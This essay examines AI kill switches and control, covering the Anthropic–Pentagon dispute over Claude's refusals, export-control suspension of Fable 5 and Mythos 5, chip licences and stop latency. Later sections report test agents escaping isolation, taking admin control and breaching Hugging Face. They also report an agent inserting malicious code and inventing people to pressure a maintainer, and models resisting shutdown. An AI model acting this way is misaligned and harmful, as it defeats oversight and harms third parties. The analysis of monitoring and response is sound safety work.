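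In 2025, the commercial version of Anthropic's model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model suit the agency's work. The government cited the episode as a reason for distrust, while Lin saw nothing in the record to suggest that the agency was unhappy with the outcome. Both readings have some merit, because Anthropic did fix the problem, but a fix that needs meetings between several organisations comes too late for a unit in combat.

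Accounts of the case list kinds of refusal but not the number of requests Claude handled, so readers cannot calculate a refusal rate from them. Rates researchers have measured on public models are a poor substitute because Claude Gov is a separate set of models.

Anthropic's strongest reply is that a deployed model does not change or degrade by itself, so a refusal rate that the department measures before deployment should still hold for the same kinds of request a year later. The department and outside cloud providers test every new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

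Even thorough testing leaves some doubt about whether a model will refuse an urgent request. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 realistic urgent requests and it refuses none of them. They can then be about 95% confident that the true refusal rate is below 0.3%. But if the rate is 0.3% and an operation involves 500 such requests, the chance of at least one refusal is 78%, assuming that refusals are independent. To be equally confident that this chance is under 5%, the testers would need about 29,000 requests without a refusal. A real operation may also produce requests that the testers didn't think to include.

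Two of the appeal judges expressed this sort of doubt at the hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same doubt applies to every large language model, and in the California case the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI model. A rival's model might refuse less often, but confirming that would require testing.

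Signing the "any lawful use" clause would not have stopped refusals either, because a contract does not change what a model learned in training. The government's better argument is that Anthropic's prohibitions help predict future refusals. A company that considers a use wrong has a motive to train its next model to refuse that use, and may train the model to refuse related tasks too.

Michael also objected to an exception that Anthropic had offered. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, the company's leaders proposed that the department could call them in real time to ask permission to cross a red line. In his memorandum, he called this a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence of any such demand beyond the usage limits themselves, and the offer made those limits more flexible. Still, a commander has good reason to dislike an override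 that depends on reaching a supplier by phone. Anthropic could only have granted or refused permission on the call, because it had no technical lock on the model to release.

### Changes in later versions

After dropping its argument about remote disabling, the government focused mainly on future models. It claimed that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect the company's moral and policy views. Michael's memorandum had also warned of "drift", in which Claude gets worse as Anthropic introduces new data.

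According to Anthropic's declarations, the company has to train a new model to update Claude, and the new model replaces the old one only after the department has tested and approved it. The department could therefore reject a version that refused too much and keep the one it had. That protects it against an openly stricter model, but keeping the old one means falling behind as better models appear.

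Tests are less useful against a hidden change that appears only in rare conditions, and the government was entitled to raise this weakness. But according to Lin, it had no articulable basis for thinking that Anthropic had tried to make such a change or planned to. She also pointed out that if the danger was secret tampering regardless of what the contract said, Anthropic could not have removed it by accepting the department's terms on 27 February, as Hegseth had demanded.

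The only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that the department no longer trusted it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defended that position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of mission-critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

### Two laws and two rulings

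Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares them for government contractors. The main differences are these:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
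| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Final ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld by two votes to one |

Lin suspended the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the § 4713 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

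In her August ruling, Lin held that a company openly enforcing its contract terms is not an "adversary" under § 3252. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. A hearing might have helped, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed models. The law also requires the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the record did not show which alternatives he had considered. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

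Katsas wrote the September opinion upholding the other designation, and Rao joined him. They held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to decline certain tasks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes their definition of the word as "arrange, operate, or control". Under that definition, the company's motive did not matter. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" and added that its restrictions made manipulation certain, not merely a risk.

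The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in the California case, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and saw no conflict between the two decisions because § 4713 does not require a bad motive. The ruling lets the department remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

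The majority reads "manipulate" very broadly. A company that stops its program from running on an insecure computer is also controlling how its product works. The Secretary would still have to find a risk to national security before excluding that company, so not every safety feature would be grounds for exclusion, but suppliers would depend heavily on his judgement.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended. PJ Media reproduces a Bloomberg Law passage that wrongly names her as the author of the majority opinion, though the same article later reports her dissent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the judges' positions correctly.

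On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the petition was still undecided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

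### Failure rates, control and retaliation

The Pentagon used Claude Gov for about a year under the two prohibitions, and before 2 March 2026 it had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic. It was therefore willing to run a model with these limits, but it refused to let a supplier keep them once it had decided that the law alone should set the limits.

Failure rates explain little of the dispute. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would be odd if he thought the model unreliable. In April, after the designation, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence that officials trusted Claude, because abruptly removing a tool can endanger an operation. Refusals may well have annoyed officers and made the demand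 for control more urgent, but the department never offered to keep the prohibitions in return for a lower refusal rate.

Such an offer would have made little sense, because the two sides disagreed about what counts as an error. If Claude had declined to direct a lawful autonomous strike, Anthropic would have called that a correct rejection and the department would have called it a false one. A gate that worked perfectly by Anthropic's standard would therefore have failed by the department's every time it blocked such a strike. More testing cannot settle this kind of disagreement, though it could settle most of the hospital analyst's complaints about blocked malware questions.

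The best explanation for the Pentagon's original demand is that it wanted control over how it used the models. Hegseth's January order covered every AI supplier, and he complained of a "veto" both in the private meeting and in his public announcement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an April order in which all three appeal judges, including Henderson, said Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation. The Joint Chiefs resisted locks on nuclear weapons partly because they too wanted control over use, but those locks gave the decision to the President, whom they had to obey. A private company has no such authority over the military, which makes the Pentagon's objection easier to defend than the Joint Chiefs'.

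Lin's finding of retaliation fits the evidence well for the government's wider measures against Anthropic, which a desire for control does not explain. If the department had only wanted a supplier without red lines, it could have let the contract end and accepted Amodei's offer to help with the move. Instead, the government cut Anthropic off from agencies with no part in national security and tried to stop defence contractors from buying Claude even for unrelated work. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

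The courts disagree about the narrower designations. Hegseth made both on the same day, but Lin found that retaliation motivated the one before her, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the other to Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract terms. Both motives were probably present. It is less clear whether Hegseth would have designated a company that refused the terms quietly. The government says he would have, but by Lin's account nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers.

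The Pentagon was also an unusually powerful operator, and it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal to provide it with AI within hours of the break with Anthropic. An operator can more easily reject a gate when a similar model is available without one. A hospital that relies on the only suitable product has less bargaining power, and it cannot threaten its supplier with the Defense Production Act.

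The designation also changed the decisions of customers who had no complaint about Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and defence contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on it. One partner, which had a contract worth millions of dollars a year and nothing to do with autonomous weapons or surveillance, switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. A business in its position risked government objections by using Claude, however well the model worked.

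## Switches held by suppliers and governments

Anthropic told the courts that it has no switch for the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems. But when customers use a model over the internet, the developer can end their service at any moment, and a government with authority over the developer can force it to do so. Even an operator that regularly tests its own stop button can therefore lose the system because of a decision in another country.

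A switch held elsewhere adds risks that the operator can prepare for but cannot make rarer:

- Mistaken orders: the holder acts on bad information, or on a danger that exists only at another customer.
- Political use: a government cuts off a country or company to punish it or to gain something in a negotiation.
- Theft of the control: an attacker who steals the holder's credentials can stop every system they cover.
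- Lost connection: if a system needs regular permission to run, a broken cable can stop it as surely as an order.
- A single point of failure: one command stops every customer at once, including the neighbouring hospital that might have helped.

These risks can reverse the power company's decision in the second section. The company accepted the switch with one false stop every two years, because the benefit was $450,000 a year and the cost was $300,000. Suppose the supplier insists on holding the switch, and a government order makes the supplier suspend the controller once in 20 years, for 18 days, at a loss of $400,000 a day. That adds $360,000 a year to the cost, bringing it to $660,000, and the company refuses. A backup controller that cut the loss to $50,000 a day would cut the extra cost to $45,000 a year. The company would then accept if the backup itself cost less than $105,000 a year.

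### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The 18 days come from a real case. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer and was provided to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

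| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and disables both models for everyone within hours |
| 26 June | The department exempts a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable to users worldwide |

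The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the order, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times (2026), reposting a Bloomberg report, says he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule applied to foreigners anywhere, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

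The order left American citizens free to use both models, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address may show that someone is in Boston, but not whether she is American or French. The order called for an access gate that Anthropic did not have, so the company shut both models down, which amounted to a false rejection rate of 100% for its American customers.

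The partial release of 26 June was easier to carry out because access depended on a customer's employer, which Anthropic could check against a list of organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's second letter, which exempted the listed organisations and their foreign employees. More than 100 organisations regained Mythos that way, according to a Reuters report carried in Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. Other partners had to wait. On 10 September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU had gained access.

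### Who was affected

Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Public authorities elsewhere in Europe had also used the models, according to Dagens' *Europe's AI dream hits a US roadblock*. In the United States, the National Security Agency reportedly lost Mythos, so the order may have weakened one of the agencies it was supposed to help.

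None of these reports describes harm to a patient or a public service. Fable had been available for only three days, so operators had had little time to become dependent on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A hospital whose software could fall back on the older Opus 4.8 kept its service with some loss of quality. The same order against a model that customers had used for two years could have done much more damage.

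Some firms may have depended on Fable without choosing to. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns about software that automatically adopts a supplier's latest model. Such a program could have switched to Fable on Tuesday and stopped working on Friday. The article advises companies to find every internal tool, agent and customer system that calls the restricted models, and to check where each sends its requests if a model is unavailable.

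### Whether the order was a mistake

Lutnick's order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a few minor flaws that other public models could find too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts.

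Anthropic later tested the claim. In one case in the Amazon report, Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but according to a New York Times report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading. The bypass was real but seems to have given attackers little they lacked, so on the public evidence this was probably a false stop.

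Whether the order was politically motivated is harder to judge, though customers faced the same outage either way. Pete Hegseth, whose department had blacklisted Anthropic in March, publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, and officials lifted the controls once the company had strengthened its safeguards.

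The order's legal basis was new, so customers could hardly have planned for it. An "is informed" letter lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and confidentially. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether answering a prompt "releases" a model, since the user never sees its code or weights. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. A House bill would give some shutdown orders a clearer legal basis.

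The episode left customers with a stricter gate. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it admits the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute lost access to the model, and when access returned, the model refused their requests more often.

### Alarm abroad and what buyers did

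European politicians reacted within days. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure if they control it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* treated the suspension as the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch". IAPP published the opposite view, that the episode was a security problem that needed better governance. Americans also lost access, which gives that view some support, though the order was aimed at foreigners.

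Much of the policy that commentators linked to the suspension predated it. The European Commission released a package on technological sovereignty on 3 June, nine days before the order. One of its proposals aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, but only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The changes of supplier that Nolan describes, such as the European Parliament's switch from Google to the French search engine Qwant, also came before the suspension.

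There is little evidence that buyers changed course afterwards. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes the German software company SAP, which wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". The French developer Mistral attracted much attention, but its chief executive conceded that it did not yet have the best language models, according to The Next Web. A technical director at a Danish security company said the shutdown had changed his view of how dependable foreign AI is, though this may or may not affect what his firm buys.

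Governments mostly tried to regain access. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reported that G7 leaders, at their summit in mid-June, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would restore their access. According to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026), the Commission acknowledged in its cybersecurity plan of 7 July that the most advanced models are developed mainly outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who can use them. The EU still took up access to Anthropic's best model when it became available. Buyers who resent a remote switch may accept it anyway if no other product is as good.

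### Chips that need a licence to run

The June order worked because Anthropic was running the models on its customers' behalf. A chip is different, since the maker normally loses control of it at the sale. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, in which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed operating licences for AI chips in data centres. The purpose was to enforce export controls on chips that smugglers had already moved. Such a licence could work as follows:

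1. The maker builds a security module into the chip. This is a small protected processor that holds a public key, a number that can verify the issuer's digital signature but cannot forge one.
2. The issuer, either the chipmaker or a regulator, signs a short file that names the chip and sets a limit, such as a date or an amount of computing.
3. When the chip starts, and at intervals afterwards, the module checks the signature, the chip's identity and the limit. It also checks that the firmware, the chip's basic control software, is genuine and up to date.
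4. Before the limit, the operator asks for a new licence. The issuer can first check who owns the chip and where it is.
5. If the licence runs out, the module slows the chip or stops it from working.

The renewal interval is a policy choice and could be anything from hours to months. The module cannot detect why a renewal has not arrived. The issuer may have refused it, the issuer's server may have crashed, or someone may have cut the data centre's connection. The design is fail-secure, so each of these events causes a lockout. If an operator installed 10,000 chips on one day with identical licences, the licences would all expire together, so it would be wise to stagger the expiry dates.

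The main argument for licences is that they could replace cruder restrictions. If the United States could stop a smuggled chip from working, it might allow sales to countries where it now fears smuggling. CNAS pointed out that many chips already contain much of the necessary technology, including checks that block unauthorised firmware. But a government that physically holds the chips could try to disable the module, so a licence that stops a small smuggler might not stop a national laboratory.

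### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, rejected such controls in August 2025. In a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switch and should not have one. He argued that a permanent control in hardware creates a single flaw that hackers can look for and owners cannot remove, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

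Reber cited the Clipper chip as a historical example. It was an American encryption device of the 1990s, and the government would have held its keys so that it could eavesdrop. Researchers found a flaw that let users evade the eavesdropping, and buyers did not want the chip. Reber accepted that phones can be wiped remotely but said this differs because the owner controls the function.

The CNAS proposal anticipated part of this. It said that chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor back doors, and it favoured licences that reveal little about the user's work. If chips obey a stop command, a thief who steals the command key can turn them all off. If they need licences, a thief who steals the signing key can issue false licences but cannot cancel genuine ones already installed. He would have to block renewals until those licences ran out to stop the chips. Reber's warning about hackers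 is therefore strongest against a command that takes effect at once. His point about trust applies to both designs, because the owner still needs someone else's permission.

Suspicion of a hidden switch can cost a supplier sales even if no switch exists. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back door, but over the following weeks Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing also wants to promote its own chipmakers, so security may not have been the only reason.

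The lawmakers' proposal, the Chip Security Act, was milder than a kill switch. As Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, it would have required exported AI chips to verify their location and officials to study further security features. Supporters could fairly reply to Nvidia that reporting a location does not stop a chip, though critics could answer that the study might lead to a feature that does. In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own optional monitoring software, which can show where chips are but, the company says, cannot control them. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress at the end of June.

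### Weapons that the seller could turn off

Arms exports raise the same problem, since the buyer depends on a weapon that its seller may later want to disable. In 2014, Islamic State fighters captured large amounts of American equipment from the Iraqi army. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, responded in Scientific American with *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*. He pointed out that phones already had kill switches and urged governments to consider them for heavy weapons.

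A working switch would have protected people threatened by the captured weapons without further weakening the Iraqi army, which had already lost them. But a buyer also has to consider the risks while it still holds the weapons. An enemy who stole the code could disarm the whole army on the first day of a war, and the seller could threaten to do the same in a dispute. The buyer could not prevent either lockout through maintenance.

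In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, some European politicians and commentators worried that the F-35, an American fighter aircraft that many European air forces fly, might contain a remote shutdown switch. The American office that runs the programme denied it. The Swiss defence ministry and Belgium's chief of defence also said that nobody could turn the aircraft off remotely, and no public evidence contradicts these denials.

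The denials did not change the fact that F-35 operators depend on American spare parts, software updates and mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise threats. If Washington withheld them, the aircraft would become less useful over weeks or months. This gradual decline is better for the operator than an instant stop because it leaves time to negotiate or find substitutes, but it gives the seller a similar kind of power.

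As with AI, the alarm had a limited effect on purchases. Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability when he questioned whether his country should buy the F-35. But Denmark announced in October 2025 that it would buy 16 more F-35s, despite its dispute with President Trump over Greenland.

### Designs that narrow the risk

An operator gets the most protection by running the AI on its own machines, with a stop button that only its own staff can press. It can do this with an open-weight model or with a delivered copy, as the Pentagon did with Claude. But then nobody outside can intervene if the operator ignores a danger to other people. As a compromise, the supplier can request a stop, which a local engineer has a fixed time to confirm or refuse. This works better for a generator, where the engineer knows what the stop would interrupt, than for a model that is helping an attacker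 at that moment.

Dividing control among several key-holders can make it less likely that theft or error will trigger a stop. Suppose a stop requires two of three holders to agree, and a thief has a 1% chance a year of obtaining each key. If the thefts are independent, the annual chance that the thief can trigger a stop is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. The arrangement also makes it more likely that a stop will be available in an emergency. If each holder is independently unreachable 10% of the time, too few holders would be available about 3% of the time, compared with 10% for a single holder.

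These figures assume that nothing affects all the holders at once. Three American companies would all have to obey the same order from Washington, so they would offer no protection against a mistaken or political order. A second American supplier has the same weakness. Mayer Brown reports that on the day of the partial release, another American developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. An operator that fears its supplier's government needs a key-holder or a backup model in another country, though a government is unlikely to let a foreigner veto what it considers a national security order.

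A grace period lets a system keep running for some time after it loses contact or permission. If a licence lasts L days and the operator renews it every r days, the system survives any interruption shorter than L − r days. But someone the issuer wants to stop may also keep using the system for up to L days.

| Length of licence | Renewal | Interruption it always survives | Longest use after the issuer decides to stop it |
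|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Every hour | 23 hours | 1 day |
| 30 days | Every day | 29 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | Every 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |

A 30-day licence with daily renewal would have outlasted the 18-day suspension in June. A hospital might reasonably insist on such a licence, while a government worried about smuggled chips would want a shorter one. They could agree to vary the period by customer, with the longest for verified hospitals and utilities. But a grace period only helps if the law lets the supplier honour it. Lutnick's order took effect at once, so Anthropic would have broken it by serving foreign customers for another 30 days.

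An engineer can download the signed licence elsewhere and carry it to an offline chip on a memory stick, so the chip can keep running if a cable breaks. But a chip without a connection may have no trustworthy clock, and its owner could set the date back to keep using an expired licence. Instead of a fixed period, the licence can allow a fixed amount of computing, which the chip counts itself. An operator would then have to buy a reserve for emergencies, since a hospital that uses its scan reader twice as much during a disaster would use up the licence in half the time.

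## Stopping an AI system in time and leaving it in a safe state

An AI system keeps acting until a stop takes effect, and a stop that comes after the damage is done is little better than no stop. Even a prompt stop can do harm if it leaves a payment half recorded or a vehicle in the middle of a junction. Before accepting a switch, an operator needs to know how fast it works and whether it leaves the system in a safe state.

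### The five steps of a stop

1. Detection: a monitor, an employee or an outsider notices that something is wrong.
2. Decision: a person or program judges that the problem justifies a stop.
3. Command: the order reaches every machine that runs the system.
4. Effect: the system stops acting and the harm stops growing.
5. Confirmation: someone checks that nothing is still running.

The first four delays must total less than the time the fault takes to cause serious harm, which safety engineers call the process safety time. For example, if the power company's AI controller begins to overheat a bearing that will fail after ten minutes, the four delays must total less than ten minutes.

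| Minutes taken | Original stop | Instant network | Better sensor | Automatic decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Decision | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Command | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11.5 | 11 | 9.5 | 6.5 |

The original stop is 90 seconds too slow to save the bearing. A better sensor would save it with 30 seconds to spare. Even an instant network would leave the stop too late, because sending the command was already the shortest step. Automating the decision saves the most time, but it removes the engineer who might have recognised a false alarm, and each false stop in the earlier example costs $400,000.

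Confirming the shutdown doesn't count towards the ten minutes, but an operator who skips it may not learn that the command failed on one machine in fifty. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one doesn't stop the system. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so a stop should not depend on the model's cooperation.

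### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

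Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

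OpenAI had seen parts of this before. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a program meant to supply them with software packages. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Monitoring had worked that day, but the decision not to stop the run was a mistake.

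A week later, heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement with tighter limits. Testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these weeks as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

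| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first confirmed command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end, and the attack begins to wind down |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems |
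| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs and connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model's family |
| 29 July | Staff find another version from that family and shut it down |

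Detection took about eleven and a half days from the agents' return to the internet, and deciding to stop the first runs and issuing the command took another five and a half hours. Detection therefore accounted for 98% of the delay. Even the alert on 19 July was about an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI made the connection three days later, after responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere.

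In the last five and a half hours, agents took full control of an underlying machine, created an administrator account and read credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool. One of them completed its assigned challenge at 17:34, three minutes before responders began to stop the runs.

The attack on Hugging Face had wound down a week earlier, but probably not because anyone deliberately stopped it. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many runs ended on 12 July, and OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack. The discovery on 29 July shows how hard it can be to confirm a stop, even inside one company. The overlooked version had little traffic, which may have made it easier to miss.

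### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity that triggered an alert if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It is also expanding its use of monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour.

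Under this rule, responders no longer have to prove that a stop is necessary. The staff who investigated the June alert had found real misconduct by the agents, so they would have had to pause the run if OpenAI classed the alert as severe. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

A team has to identify an activity before it can pause it. The July alert reported odd requests from accounts connected with Artifactory, and OpenAI linked them to ExploitGym only later. The company is therefore building tools to find and halt tests across its systems by type of agent, task or workload. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

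OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own judgement, made in hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess its planned fixes.

The rule also leads to more needless pauses. Suppose there are 100 severe alerts, of which two are real, and responders clear 70 of the 98 false alarms in time. They will then pause the system 30 times, 28 of them needlessly. In a laboratory, a needless pause delays an experiment, but a hospital that applied the same rule to patient monitoring would needlessly interrupt care 28 times unless a backup could take over.

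Faster automation makes this problem more urgent. OpenAI aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. If no person had been involved in the decision, the system would also have paused for the 70 alarms that responders cleared.

### An hour at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month and stopped it much faster. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

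In ten runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

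| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the activity to the alert | About 11½ days | Up to three days |
| From the alert to the stop | 5 hours 34 minutes until the first runs began to stop | At most an hour until every run had ended |
| Size of the test | Tens of thousands of agents | 122 runs |

AISI had an easier job because its alert pointed to a particular test machine and there were far fewer runs to deal with. Staff also halted every related test and cut internal access to the most capable models, instead of searching for the runs at fault.

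A broad stop caused little disruption because nobody outside AISI depended on the tests. The same was true at OpenAI, which says the incident did not affect its products. An operator whose customers need the system should not expect its staff to act in an hour just because AISI's did, even if they are willing to press the switch.

AISI took much longer to detect the activity than to respond to it. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it only after it had happened. AISI is now adding monitors that watch a test as it runs and can block actions outside the test's scope.

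### What continues after the model stops

Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent orders an $80,000 payment to a supplier, and the hospital halts the agent before it records the payment. The bank still completes the transfer. The next morning, a clerk finds an invoice that looks unpaid and pays it again.

The hospital can prevent this with ordinary accounting software. The program that sends payments should record each one before sending it and again when the bank confirms it, so the clerk can see which ones may not have gone through. If every payment carries a unique reference, the bank can reject duplicates. The hospital could also hold large payments for 15 minutes, during which a stop would still cancel them. This allows more time for the first four steps.

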